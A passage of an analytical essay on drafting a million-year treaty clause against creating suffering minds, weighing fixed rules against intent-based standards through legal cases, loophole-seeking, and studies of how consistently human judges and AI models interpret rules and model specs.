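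The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave an everyday version of the same distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A parent who tells his children not to treat others unfairly probably has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean that only those examples count, and he is willing to be convinced by a child that something he had thought fair was unfair. He wants the children to be fair, and his opinions about fairness are only his best guess at what that involves.

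Updating the signatories' beliefs doesn't always help the Stewards. They might have been sure that any machine screaming and flinching like an injured animal was in pain. If researchers later showed that one such machine felt nothing, a tribunal applying the signatories' purpose would let the Builders run it.

An intent-based clause is a standard when judged by timing, because nobody works out what it requires of the slow mind until someone proposes to build one. It is still narrower than a law against "excessive" speed, under which a court can weigh whatever it considers relevant. The signatories' aim was settled when they signed. A later tribunal may find that aim hard to establish, but it has no authority to improve on it. The Builders can therefore study the aim before they design anything, although they can't look up the answer as they could in the annex.

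The aim should also last longer than a definition, because it contains no assumptions about the world that could turn out false. But people may achieve the aim or stop having a reason to pursue it.

Aims and beliefs are not always easy to separate. Suppose the slow mind reports that it would not give up its century of struggle for anything. More science might not settle whether a state that a mind endorses is suffering, and the signatories may never have considered the question. Unless the tribunal can ask preserved minds of the signatories, it will have to use its own judgment to decide how their aim applies, and its present values will then affect the ruling.

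### Commerce on the San Juan River

Courts have had to choose between original and current meanings in treaties with no end date. In 1858, a treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua settled their border along the San Juan River. It gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the river and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate about 140 kilometres of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua began charging fees for passengers on Costa Rican boats in the 1990s, and Costa Rica sued in 2005.

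In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice first had to decide whether "objetos" meant goods or purposes. Nicaragua favored the translation "with articles of trade", which would have limited the navigation right to cargo. The court chose purposes because it thought Nicaragua's reading made nonsense of the rest of the sentence, which continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", and because both countries had translated the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" for an arbitration in 1887.

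The remaining dispute was over the word "comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 it meant trade in goods, and that only that meaning was faithful to the drafters' intent. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a good profit, but said nobody then called this commerce. Costa Rica cited old editions of the Spanish Academy's dictionary, which gave dealings between peoples as a second meaning, and claimed that even trips by its public officials counted as "comercio".

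The judges rejected both positions. Their reasoning went as follows:

1. A court must follow the parties' common intention, which they formed when they made the treaty.
2. The parties may have intended, even then, that the meaning of some words could change. A court that applies the newer meaning of those words is respecting the original intention.
3. If the parties used a generic term, they must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve. If they also made the treaty for a very long or unlimited time, a court should presume that they wanted the term to evolve.
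4. "Commerce" is generic, because it refers to a class of activity, and the 1858 treaty has no end date.
5. The present meaning therefore applies, even if the word meant something narrower in 1858.

Costa Rican boats could therefore carry paying passengers, including tourists, as long as they charged more than a token price. Boats on government business did not qualify.

The protection clause would easily meet both conditions, since "suffers" covers a class of states and the agreement has no end date. But the judges' formula uses the word's meaning at the time of the ruling, which may differ from the clause's purpose. If ordinary speakers in the year 400,000 used "suffering" only for physical damage, a tribunal that applied that meaning would let the Builders run an undamaged mind in permanent despair. An intent-based clause should therefore state that the facts and the science may change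 but the aim stays the same, even if the word's meaning changes.

The judges came closer to this when they considered the villagers on the Costa Rican bank, who used the river to reach schools and doctors. The judges accepted no reading of "commerce" that covered these free trips. They still held that the villagers could make them, because the treaty's drafters could not have intended to cut the villagers off from the river when they drew the border along its bank.

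The judges also listed cases in which the court had kept to a term's original meaning. One concerned "the centre of the main channel" in an Anglo-German border agreement of 1890. The judges didn't explain in general terms what separates such phrases from "commerce", but a border that moved whenever the meaning of its words changed would defeat the purpose of drawing one, and the same is true of the allotment clause.

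The presumption comes from a 1978 dispute between Greece and Turkey, in which the court applied it to the phrase "territorial status". Bjorge (2011), in *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights*, notes that lawyers had associated evolving interpretation mainly with regimes such as the European Convention on Human Rights, and that it had been less evident in general international law. In December 2009, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body reasoned similarly when it held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered electronic distribution as well as discs. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice repeated its 2009 reasoning about evolving terms and held that a 1975 duty to protect the river now required an environmental impact assessment before a state approved an industrial project that might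 seriously harm its neighbour. *Pulp Mills* resembles an intent-based clause more than the ruling on commerce does, because the duty to protect the river stayed the same and only the accepted way of fulfilling it changed.

In 2018, the United Nations' International Law Commission also tied a term's evolving meaning to what the parties presumably intended at signing. The court relied on the 2009 judgment in a later case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. According to that case's headnote at Open Casebook, Nicaragua had again breached Costa Rica's navigation rights.

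The 1858 treaty was 151 years old when the court ruled on it, and the judges could still read its drafts and consult dictionaries of the period. A tribunal in the distant future would have a much harder task unless the signatories recorded their aim for such a reader.

### Money left to end slavery

Sometimes a document's wording stays clear, but changes in the world make its purpose obsolete. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 for a board of trustees to spend on books, newspapers, speeches and other means to "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left the same trustees another $2,000 to help people who escaped from slavery. Some of his heirs challenged the will, and the case was still before the Massachusetts court when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

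The heirs then made a new argument, according to the report of *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), that Jackson had wanted to free the slaves, not to feed or educate them. Since the slaves were free, they said, he had everything he wanted, and the money should go to his family.

The court disagreed and applied *cy pres*, a doctrine named from the old French for "as near as possible". If circumstances change and a donor's plan for a gift to a lawful charity becomes impracticable, a court directs the money to the nearest workable use. In this case, the court called the donor's intention its "lodestone" and said that it could not alter a gift for policy or convenience while anyone could still carry out the donor's directions.

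The heirs and the court both claimed to be following Jackson's intent, but they described it at different levels of generality. If his aim was to free the slaves, the nation had achieved it. The court said that his immediate purpose was "the moral education of the people" and that his ultimate object was to improve the condition of Black Americans. Neither task was finished. As evidence, it pointed to his gift for fugitives and his wish that the trustees become a permanent organization. It also compared a third gift, for women's rights, which he had wanted to last only until women had equal rights. He had put no such limit on the money for ending slavery. (The court struck down the women's rights gift for another reason, because it did not count a campaign to change the law as a charity.)

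English judges had already faced similar problems. In 1670, Lady Mico left £1,000 to "redeem poor slaves". After Britain abolished slavery, a court spent the fund on educating the people freed in the colonies. When leprosy had almost disappeared from England, another court gave a leper hospital's income to a general infirmary, which had to give preference to any lepers who came.

These courts tried to preserve the donor's aim, but choosing the nearest use can also preserve an activity after its aim is gone. John Snell, who died in 1679, left money to educate Scots at Oxford on condition that they become clergymen and return to Scotland. Snell was an Episcopalian, and Scotland's established church was then Episcopalian too. Scotland soon became Presbyterian again, which defeated his larger purpose. The courts kept sending Scots to Oxford and eventually confirmed a scheme that did not require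 them to enter the clergy. A tribunal that followed this example might keep inspecting Builder workshops for thousands of years after inspections stopped preventing anything.

Francis Jackson chose his own trustees, but the seven who served split four to three over how to spend his money. The majority wanted to give part of it to an abolitionist newspaper, the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, and the rest to an organization that ran schools for freed people. The minority wanted all of it to go to the schools. The court sided with the minority, reasoning that educating former slaves was the closest thing left to freeing them.

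The quarrel continued after that. According to *Attorney General v. Garrison*, four trustees thought that no more than $5,000 should go to the schools, and the court had to hold unanimously that its decree should be read as written. A catalogue note at Digital Commonwealth describes a letter by Edmund Jackson, a trustee and the donor's brother. He had supported giving $4,200 to the newspaper as a compromise between the factions, and he doubted that the court had any right to rule on the legacy.

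Within six years of Jackson's death, the people he trusted most could not agree on what he had wanted from one sentence. The Stewards and the Builders should expect worse disagreement unless they state the aim at a chosen level of generality. "To prevent states that are bad for the minds that are in them" is much broader than "to prevent pain". "To make sure that minds live well" is broader still, and could forbid the Builders to run a mind that was merely bored. The parties should also say whether the duty ends, and when.

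### Whether a fixed term is itself the parties' intent

Applying a purpose can also conflict with intent, because parties who write a precise term may have wanted a court to apply it even when it misses its purpose. In *Contract Design and the Structure of Contractual Intent* (2009), Kraus and Scott distinguish the ends that parties want from the means they choose to reach them. They argue that a court that overrides the means to serve the ends goes against part of what the parties intended.

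In their main example, a 1967 contract, the Aluminum Company of America (ALCOA) agreed to turn alumina into aluminum for Essex, a maker of wire products, until 1983, and Essex could extend the deal to 1988. The starting price was 15 cents a pound. Three of those cents covered ALCOA's non-labor production costs and rose or fell with a government index of wholesale prices for industrial goods. At Essex's insistence, the total price could never exceed 65 percent of a published market price for aluminum, but ALCOA didn't ask for a minimum price.

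The companies had checked that the index tracked these costs well in earlier years. But after 1973, oil prices and pollution controls drove up the cost of electricity, their largest component. Between 1968 and 1978, the index roughly doubled, while the costs it was supposed to track rose more than fivefold. ALCOA had hoped to earn about 4 cents a pound, but in 1978 it lost more than 10. Meanwhile, Essex was reselling some of the aluminum for about twice what it had paid.

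The judge who heard ALCOA's lawsuit, Teitelbaum (1980), in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.*, found that ALCOA would lose more than $60 million over the life of the contract. He held that both companies had been mistaken about the index, and that they had meant to take a limited risk in which ALCOA's profit might vary between about 1 and 7 cents a pound. He therefore rewrote the price as

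min(cap, max(original formula, ALCOA's costs + 1 cent).

With costs of about 35 cents a pound and a formula price of about 25 cents, ALCOA would have received about 36 cents a pound in 1979. This restored only the bottom of the range the companies had expected, so Essex kept much of its good bargain.

Kraus and Scott accept that the judge may have identified the companies' ends correctly, but they object to a court intervening when a price index goes wrong. The companies could have agreed that Essex would pay ALCOA's actual costs plus a profit, but such contracts weaken the seller's reason to save money, force it to reveal confidential figures, and are hard to monitor. An index avoids these problems but may fail to track actual costs. If courts step in whenever an index fails badly, companies can't get the certainty that an index is supposed to provide.

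Teitelbaum's answer to the missing minimum was that the companies considered the danger too remote to be worth more drafting. Kraus and Scott reply that careful efforts to reduce a risk don't show that the parties made their deal conditional on avoiding it. They also argue that a contract can allocate a risk nobody foresaw. Nobody foresaw the exact mix of an oil embargo, inflation and rising demand, but everyone knew that costs might change for some reason. Whether the parties foresaw an event depends on how generally one describes it, and the law has no principled way to choose the description. The heirs and the court in Boston had disagreed about Jackson's aim for much the same reason.

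Kraus and Scott seem to have the better argument about this contract, mainly because Essex had asked for a limit in one direction and ALCOA had not asked for one in the other. Other courts have not followed the ruling. Kraus and Scott's evidence about what businesses generally want is weaker. They cite a study of 2,865 public-company contracts, in which companies chose New York law 46 percent of the time and California law less than 8 percent of the time. New York courts enforce written terms strictly, while California courts intervene more readily. But companies may also choose New York because it is a financial centre with many experienced commercial lawyers.

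The objection has less force against an intent-based clause than against what happened to ALCOA. Kraus and Scott want courts to enforce precise terms strictly unless the parties have expressly given them the power to use hindsight. Parties who write an intent-based clause have given that power, so a tribunal that applies their purpose is using the means they chose. The danger is that the tribunal will also use that power on other terms. Once a treaty required it to look for the signatories' purposes, the Builders could argue that the catalogue of stars was meant to produce a fair division, that it no longer does, and that some of the Stewards' stars should be transferred.

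To meet this objection, an intent-based clause has to state that the tribunal may apply the clause's purpose even when it conflicts with the signatories' own beliefs and examples. It also has to name the terms that no purpose can override, such as the catalogue. For any fixed term that the tribunal may override, the parties need to define what counts as failure. ALCOA and Essex had agreed to choose a substitute, by arbitration if necessary, if the index became unavailable. They had not provided for an index that the government still published every month but that no longer served its purpose.

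The parties to a 16-year contract can reasonably hope that their index will last, but the drafters of the protection clause know that their annex will almost certainly fail at some point over millions of years. Their silence about that failure is therefore poor evidence that they were content to live with it. But they also have more reason than ALCOA to provide for it in writing, so a tribunal might well suspect that they said nothing because they could not agree.

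### Whether rivals have a common intent

The other difficulty is that there may be no shared purpose to find. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. Three people might support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because people owe something to nature, another because an ecosystem depends on the species, and the third because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein mostly admires such agreements because they let people who disagree deeply live together without having to defeat one another's basic convictions.

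The disagreement matters once a new case arises in which the reasons lead to different conclusions. If chemists learned to make the medicine without the species, the law's supporters would no longer agree about what its purpose required. In the treaty, the reasons differ from the start. The Stewards agreed to the protection clause to prevent suffering, and the Builders agreed to it to get more stars. A tribunal that asked what the signatories intended might find that they had opposite aims.

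Teitelbaum dealt with a version of this problem. Essex's chairman testified that he had no particular concern for ALCOA's well-being and had negotiated only for Essex. Essex argued that the mistake about the index was therefore ALCOA's alone. Teitelbaum replied that the chairman had understood that the index was meant to protect ALCOA from foreseeable changes in its costs, and that he did not also have to want ALCOA protected. Whatever one thinks of the rest of the ruling, this distinction is useful because it means the protection clause can have a purpose that both sides understood even if the Builders do not care about suffering.

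That reply works only if both sides understood the same purpose. Perhaps the Stewards took "suffers" to cover any state that a mind desperately wants to leave, while the Builders were thinking of physical pain. The slow mind's century of struggle would then count as suffering on the Stewards' reading but not on the Builders'. No common purpose would cover it, and a tribunal that claimed to find one would actually be applying its own present values.

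The parties can look for such gaps before signing by testing their own negotiators on Diver's hypothetical cases. If the two sides agreed on all of 300 cases chosen at random from a large collection, they could be about 95 percent confident that they disagreed on no more than 1 percent of that collection. The test would probably reveal a disagreement as basic as the one between pain and longing. The parties could then write the agreed purpose into the clause, so that no later tribunal would need to infer it from the motives of people who wanted different things.

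If the two sides can't agree on a purpose, they can agree on whose purpose will govern. The clause might forbid minds that suffer "in the sense that the Stewards were trying to prevent". This gives the tribunal a single aim to find, but it exposes the Builders to a risk of unknown size. If that sense covered nine-tenths of the minds they could build, the Builders would have to accept far more restraint than either side had expected when they agreed how many stars to exchange for it. The Builders would probably demand a ceiling on the burden, and any ceiling could leave some suffering minds running.

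Sunstein's work suggests a more modest approach. Judges who disagree about theory often reason by analogy from particular cases on which they agree. The parties could list minds that they both accept as suffering and tell the tribunal to forbid whatever is relevantly similar. This should work for the near successors of the listed minds. But the tribunal would have to decide whether the slow mind's speed was a relevant difference, which a shared purpose was supposed to settle.

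The clause therefore also needs a default for cases where the tribunal finds no common purpose. For example, it could bar the Builders from running the mind in question until both parties agree. Every gap in the shared understanding would then disadvantage the Builders, giving them a strong reason to raise the hard cases during the negotiations.

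## Predicting, verifying and evading each kind of term

Even if the negotiators agree on the purpose of the protection clause, people still have to apply it. Before the Builders run a new mind, they need to know whether the tribunal will allow it. The tribunal then needs to find out what they ran. If the treaty has tribunals around several stars, they also need to reach the same answer. A term can serve one of these needs well and another badly.

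Predictability is how well a party can tell, before acting, what a tribunal would decide. Verifiability is whether a tribunal can establish the relevant facts with a justifiable amount of effort and expense. Agreement between interpreters is how often different people or machines reach the same result when applying the same term to the same facts.

The annex's one-second limit is very predictable, because the Builders can time the activity pattern on their own machines. But if they wipe a machine afterwards, nobody can check a century later whether the pattern lasted 0.9 seconds or nine. By contrast, the tribunal would need no instruments to see that a workshop openly selling recordings of minds in agony defeated the purpose of the clause.

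Interpreters can also agree on a result that nobody could have predicted. For example, they might all rule against a mind because of scientific findings made centuries after the Builders first ran it.

The opposite combination appeared in an experiment on AI advice. Rizner reports in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that he and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 answers from five AI systems about whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract paid once the new offer passed about $2,001. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. Anyone who knew which of these two models would answer could predict the advice almost perfectly, but two parties who each consulted a different one would usually get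 opposite advice on the same facts. This is a working paper from a company that sells legal software, and it tested advice rather than judgments, but a gap of 96 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

Wording alone doesn't determine predictability. Korobkin points out that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour becomes hard to predict if judges often excuse faster driving. He also thinks a duty to do what others in the same business do may be easier to follow than a complicated list. The clauses in the running example compare roughly as follows:

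| | Can a party predict the ruling? | Can a tribunal check the facts? | Would interpreters agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allotment clause, fixed definition | Yes, for almost every object | Yes, unless someone took the object apart long ago | Yes |
| Allotment clause, intent-based | Poorly | Only by valuing everything both parties own | Probably not, because they would have to choose a measure of value |
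| Protection clause, fixed definition | Yes | Only with the machine or a reliable log | Yes, if they trust the log |
| Protection clause, intent-based | Well for familiar minds, badly for strange ones | Sometimes, from whatever evidence survives | More often for familiar minds than for strange ones |

### Evidence that disappears

Over very long periods, a vague term can be easier to verify than a precise one. Economists usually consider precise terms easier to verify, because a court can weigh a widget more easily than it can judge the widget's quality. But under the annex, the outcome depends only on how long one pattern lasted, while a tribunal applying the purpose of the clause can also consider design plans, energy records or the testimony of other minds.

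Suppose that each kind of evidence has an even chance of surviving 10,000 years, and that a dispute arises 30,000 years after the event. The log that the annex requires will have survived with a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 percent. If any one of ten independent kinds of evidence would do, the chance that at least one has survived is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74 percent.

Real evidence is less independent than this, because Builders who wiped the log would probably destroy the plans too. The surviving evidence must also prove that a mind suffered, which may be much harder than proving how long a pattern lasted.

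If the parties kept several copies of the logs and corrected errors by majority vote, as Finnveden and colleagues proposed for other records, almost nothing would be lost. But this would preserve a false log just as well. The fixed protection clause therefore depends on who controls the instrument at the time of recording. If the Builders control it, the Stewards cannot enforce the clause, even though its definition is precise.

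### How consistently human judges decide

Some direct evidence comes from experiments in which real judges decide invented cases. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics, so a party that studied them to predict the next case would have learned little about what influenced the judges.

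*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022) reports an experiment comparing a rule with a standard. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. Some judges had to apply an old rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply the modern standard and choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic. They found "at best weak evidence" that the law affected the decisions at all, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. The abstract of a 2019 draft of the paper had claimed stronger evidence that rules constrain more.

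This test is mostly weak, so it gives little reason to think that rules and standards constrain judges equally. Comparing their effects requires measuring how much decisions changed when the accident moved to another state, both under the rule and under the standard. This splits 61 judges into four groups of about 15. If each group were evenly divided, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 50 percentage points either way. The margin would be smaller if most judges in a group agreed, but the test could still miss a large difference.

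Spamann and Klerman add in a later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), that decisions were less predictable than they expected, even under seemingly clear rules. They also report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to reach the result the old rule would have required. A tribunal applying an intent-based clause might likewise fall back on a familiar definition of suffering, even though the parties chose the clause to avoid depending on one.

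### How consistently AI models decide

AI models decided the same two cases more consistently than human judges did. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions while sympathy for the defendant did not. Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated the car accident experiment. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally expected result every time under both the rule and the standard. The human judges had followed the law more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant.

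The experiment counts any departure from a straightforward reading of the law as an "error", but a judge who departs from that reading under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner himself expressed doubts about the models' consistency. He observed that law students, like the models, apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He also said that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision.

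Models largely stop agreeing when they have to apply broad statements of values. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and reworded each as a rule. Five models then judged whether the AI's side of 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85 percent.

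*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document that combines general principles with specific rules. Three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed between 67.5 and 76.8 percent of the time, or about 72 percent on average. Because the models approved most responses, they would have agreed about 52 percent of the time by chance. Their agreement was therefore about 20 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 48, which gives the reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

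In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one that omitted both and said nothing false about the rest. One judge found that this complied with the Spec, while another thought that leaving out well-established theories violated its requirement for factual accuracy. The Stewards and the Builders could easily have the same disagreement about whether an omission can be a breach if the Builders found a mind in distress, one they had not made, and left it running.

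The researchers had written their prompts to set two values against each other, so agreement on everyday questions may be much higher. The car accident, however, was a textbook problem with an accepted answer. Consistency probably depends at least as much on whether the question has an accepted answer as on whether a human or a machine decides it. The slow mind is closer to the home-school case than to the car accident.

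### Redrafting until the interpreters agree

Drafters can use these disagreements to find faults before anyone signs. Zhang and colleagues also compared how five OpenAI models responded to the same prompts. All five failed the compliance check in 0.7 percent of cases where their responses were most alike, and in 9.7 percent of cases where they differed most. If very different responses all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. The researchers found such contradictions when they read the cases.

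He et al. also had a model rewrite rules. They took five of the rules that caused the most disagreement and tested each draft by telling one model to read it in twelve ways, such as narrowly, broadly or in light of the whole text. Their disagreement score is 0 when all twelve readings give the same result and 1 when they split evenly. It would be about 0.41 if one reading differed from the other eleven in every conversation. The five original rules scored between 0.27 and 0.41, and the best revisions between 0.02 and 0.10.

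One original rule required every response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision required only that a response not "promote or condone" them. This substantially changed the rule's meaning, though most of the seven people who reviewed the revision saw no such change. A response about baking bread doesn't oppose torture, so a strict reader could say that it breaks the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the revision. The redraft probably reduced disagreement partly by asking for less. If the negotiators redrafted the protection clause similarly, they might turn a duty to prevent suffering into a duty not to cause it, and their test scores would improve. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still expresses its author's intent.

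Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, without changing the text, usually reduced disagreement, though some rules improved under almost any method and others under only a few. Without instructions, the models tended to read most rules broadly. A treaty should therefore specify how to interpret it, and the negotiators should test the wording and the method together.

### What a few months of tests can show

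These experiments measured agreement at one moment among models that had learned from much the same recent writing and used words in much the same way. If such similar interpreters already disagree about a clause, its drafters have good reason to expect disagreement later, unless a tribunal settles the point and its successors follow the ruling. The tests can therefore help the parties reject bad drafts.

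They are much less useful for showing that a draft is safe. If a tribunal decides 10,000 test cases without a mistake, the parties can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate on such cases is no more than 3 in 10,000. At one dispute a year, that rate would still allow 300 wrong rulings in a million years. The calculation also assumes that future disputes resemble the test cases, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

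Models may also agree because they share a mistake. If they all learned from human writing that slow things don't feel, they might all approve the slow mind, and the negotiators would see perfect consistency.

Rizner suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI could name a "model of record" in their contract. The Stewards and the Builders could store a model when they sign and make it the tribunal. They would not have to worry about different models disagreeing, and if the Builders had a copy, they could ask it about a design before building anything. An intent-based clause would then work almost like a rule, because the model would already determine the answer to every question it could understand, even though nobody had written the answers down. But like the stored minds that Finnveden and colleagues proposed, the model would have to learn about new kinds of mind, so an answer the Builders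 received a century ago might no longer hold.

### Whether cheap prediction ends the choice

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett made the general case for this kind of system in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers choose between rules and standards because it is expensive to work out in advance what the law should require in every situation.
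2. Machines that learn from large amounts of data will make this much cheaper. They can predict how a court would apply a standard, or which conduct would best achieve a lawmaker's objective.
3. Better communications can deliver the result to each person just before it is needed, as a simple instruction that Casey and Niblett call a microdirective.
4. Lawmakers can then state a broad objective, while citizens receive something as definite as a rule. The choice between rules and standards largely disappears.

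A law against excessive speed would become a speed limit that changed with traffic and weather and was displayed on the dashboard. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* similarly predicts "computable standards and dynamic rules".

In Kaplow's terms, the machine works out the law's content before the conduct, as the drafter of a rule does, but only for situations that arise, as a court does. This is an improvement for unusual questions, such as who owns a planet that a passing star has captured. A machine could settle that question at very little cost in the years before the capture.

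The argument depends on courts continuing to make decisions for the machine to predict. *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, a paper on whether AI can predict how people judge what is reasonable, starts from the fact that such judgments rest on intuition and are hard for judges to anticipate. A machine can learn those intuitions only from people who still make such judgments. If everyone obeys the machine and no dispute reaches a human court, its examples get older every year, and by the year 900,000 it might be predicting what a court would have decided 899,000 years earlier.

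Lawmakers can avoid this problem by giving the machine an objective instead of a court to imitate. For driving, they might tell it to minimize the combined cost of accidents and delays. But people have to decide how to measure those costs, and that choice is a fixed definition. An instruction to minimize suffering also needs a measure of suffering, so the drafters face the same problem they had when they wrote the annex.

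The machine also needs to observe the relevant facts before anyone acts. It can measure a car's speed or a planet's orbit, but it may be unable to tell whether a proposed mind will suffer until someone runs that mind, and it may have to rely solely on the Builders' description. Copies of the machine around distant stars would learn of discoveries at different times, so two copies could give opposite instructions about identical minds.

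Casey and Niblett's argument is therefore most convincing for frequent, observable conduct with an objective that people already know how to measure. The predictive technology they describe could almost remove the need to choose between rules and standards for interstellar traffic. For the protection clause, it would make advice easier to get but would not show what determines the right answer.

### Going up to the line

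The Builders may also look for ways to follow the words of a term while defeating its purpose. Under the annex, they could run the forbidden pattern for 0.99 seconds, pause for a thousandth of a second and start it again. Under the allotment clause, a star's owner gets every body in orbit around it, so the Builders could tow planets away from the Stewards' stars and put them in orbit around their own. A tribunal confined to the text would have to allow both schemes.

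Fraud and tax shelters, which Kaplow also discusses, are familiar examples of the problem. Swindlers would read any list of forbidden frauds and invent new ones.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the most famous American tax case of this kind, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a new corporation, had her company transfer the shares to it, dissolved it within a week, and took the shares as part of a corporate reorganization, which the law taxed more lightly. She had followed every step in the statute. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the new corporation had no business purpose, so the transaction was not the kind of reorganization the statute was meant to cover.

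David Weisbach explained why tax law needs such doctrines in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Ordinarily, the drafter of a rule can ignore rare cases, because a mistake about them does little harm. But taxpayers choose their own transactions, so if a rule taxes a rare transaction too lightly, that transaction will soon become common. The drafter then has to add another rule, which has its own neglected cases, and the tax code keeps getting more complicated. If courts can override abusive results under a general standard, the ordinary rules can stay simple.

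This weakens Kaplow's advice to settle common questions by rule and leave rare ones to a court. A drafter can no longer estimate Kaplow's *n*, the number of times a question comes up, because the opponent can increase it. Nobody drafting the annex would have listed patterns of 0.99 seconds as a separate case, but they might become the most common patterns in Builder space once the annex took effect.

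### A million years to look for loopholes

A longer treaty gives each side more time to find gaps in the rules. Suppose the Builders find a usable gap in the annex once every 10,000 years on average. The chance that they haven't found one is 37 percent after 10,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. If nobody can amend the annex, they will know of a usable gap for, on average, about 99 percent of a million-year treaty.

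Repairs greatly reduce how long the annex is open to exploitation. If the parties take 100 years to notice and close each gap, and the repaired annex is no harder to exploit than the old one, gaps will be open only about 1 percent of the time. If they take 1,000 years, gaps will be open about 9 percent of the time. The Stewards should therefore care less about writing a perfect annex than about detecting and stopping schemes quickly. With this kind of gap, unlike ordinary obsolescence, an opponent has every reason to keep it secret.

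The number of gaps also depends on the subject. A clause that gives a named star to the Stewards has few gaps, apart from those in phrases such as "in orbit around". The annex uses a pattern as a proxy for suffering, which nobody can measure directly, so the Builders can search for any case where one occurs without the other.

### What a purpose test deters

An intent-based clause catches the millisecond pause, since the interruption does nothing for the mind. It can also deter the Builders from harmless projects. Suppose a harmless design is worth 100 to them, the penalty for a breach is 1,000, and they think there is a 15 percent chance that the tribunal will wrongly condemn it. The expected penalty is 150, more than the design is worth, so they abandon it. If the Stewards raise the penalty to 5,000 to discourage hidden violations, the Builders will give up any such design with more than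 a 2 percent chance of a wrongful ruling.

Hindsight bias could make those mistakes more likely. Korobkin lists it among the biases that may affect rules and standards differently. A tribunal that already knows a mind suffered may find it hard to believe that the Builders could not have known.

A fixed penalty can also look like a price. When the contract in Rizner's experiment specified damages for breach, the models recommended breaking it 8.9 percentage points more often on average. Earlier research found a similar effect in people. The Builders might treat a stated penalty for each suffering mind as a fee that entitles them to create one.

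Tax authorities make vague standards less worrying by ruling on some transactions in advance. The tribunal could likewise reassure honest Builders by ruling on new designs before anyone runs them, which the Stewards might want anyway. However, every ruling would also help dishonest Builders learn how far they could go without breaching the standard. The tribunal could limit this by ruling only on complete designs that a party intended to build, and by withdrawing permission if the description of the design proved false.

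### Building first and asking later

The Builders might also try to influence what the standard requires. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that doesn't know how much it would cost banks to hold more capital as protection against failure. The regulator has to guess this cost if it sets a rule, but under a standard it can watch what banks do first and infer the cost from that. This works well when there are many small banks, because none of them can affect the final requirement alone. But a single large bank can deliberately hold too little capital, and the regulator will accept the low level if correcting it later would be very expensive.

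The Builders are in the same position as the single large bank. Suppose that avoiding some form of distress in a new type of mind is worth 300 on the tribunal's scale, and that redesigning the mind costs 100 before construction and 400 afterwards. A tribunal weighing costs and benefits would require the redesign if the Builders asked first. If they built the minds before seeking a ruling, the tribunal would let the design stand, because the change would now cost more than it was worth. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a regulator in this situation may do better with a rule, since the bank then knows the requirement before it acts and can't influence it.

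An intent-based clause can resist this tactic if it bars the tribunal from considering how much it would take to undo whatever a party built without permission. The tribunal would have to comply even when that meant rebuilding an entire star system, and the Builders might reasonably doubt that it would.

### Searching the judge

Under a purpose test, the Builders can't rely on a gap in the text, but they can look for an argument that misleads the tribunal. Wei Dai's worry that a civilisation might accept a bad argument applies here, with the added problem that an opponent is searching for one.

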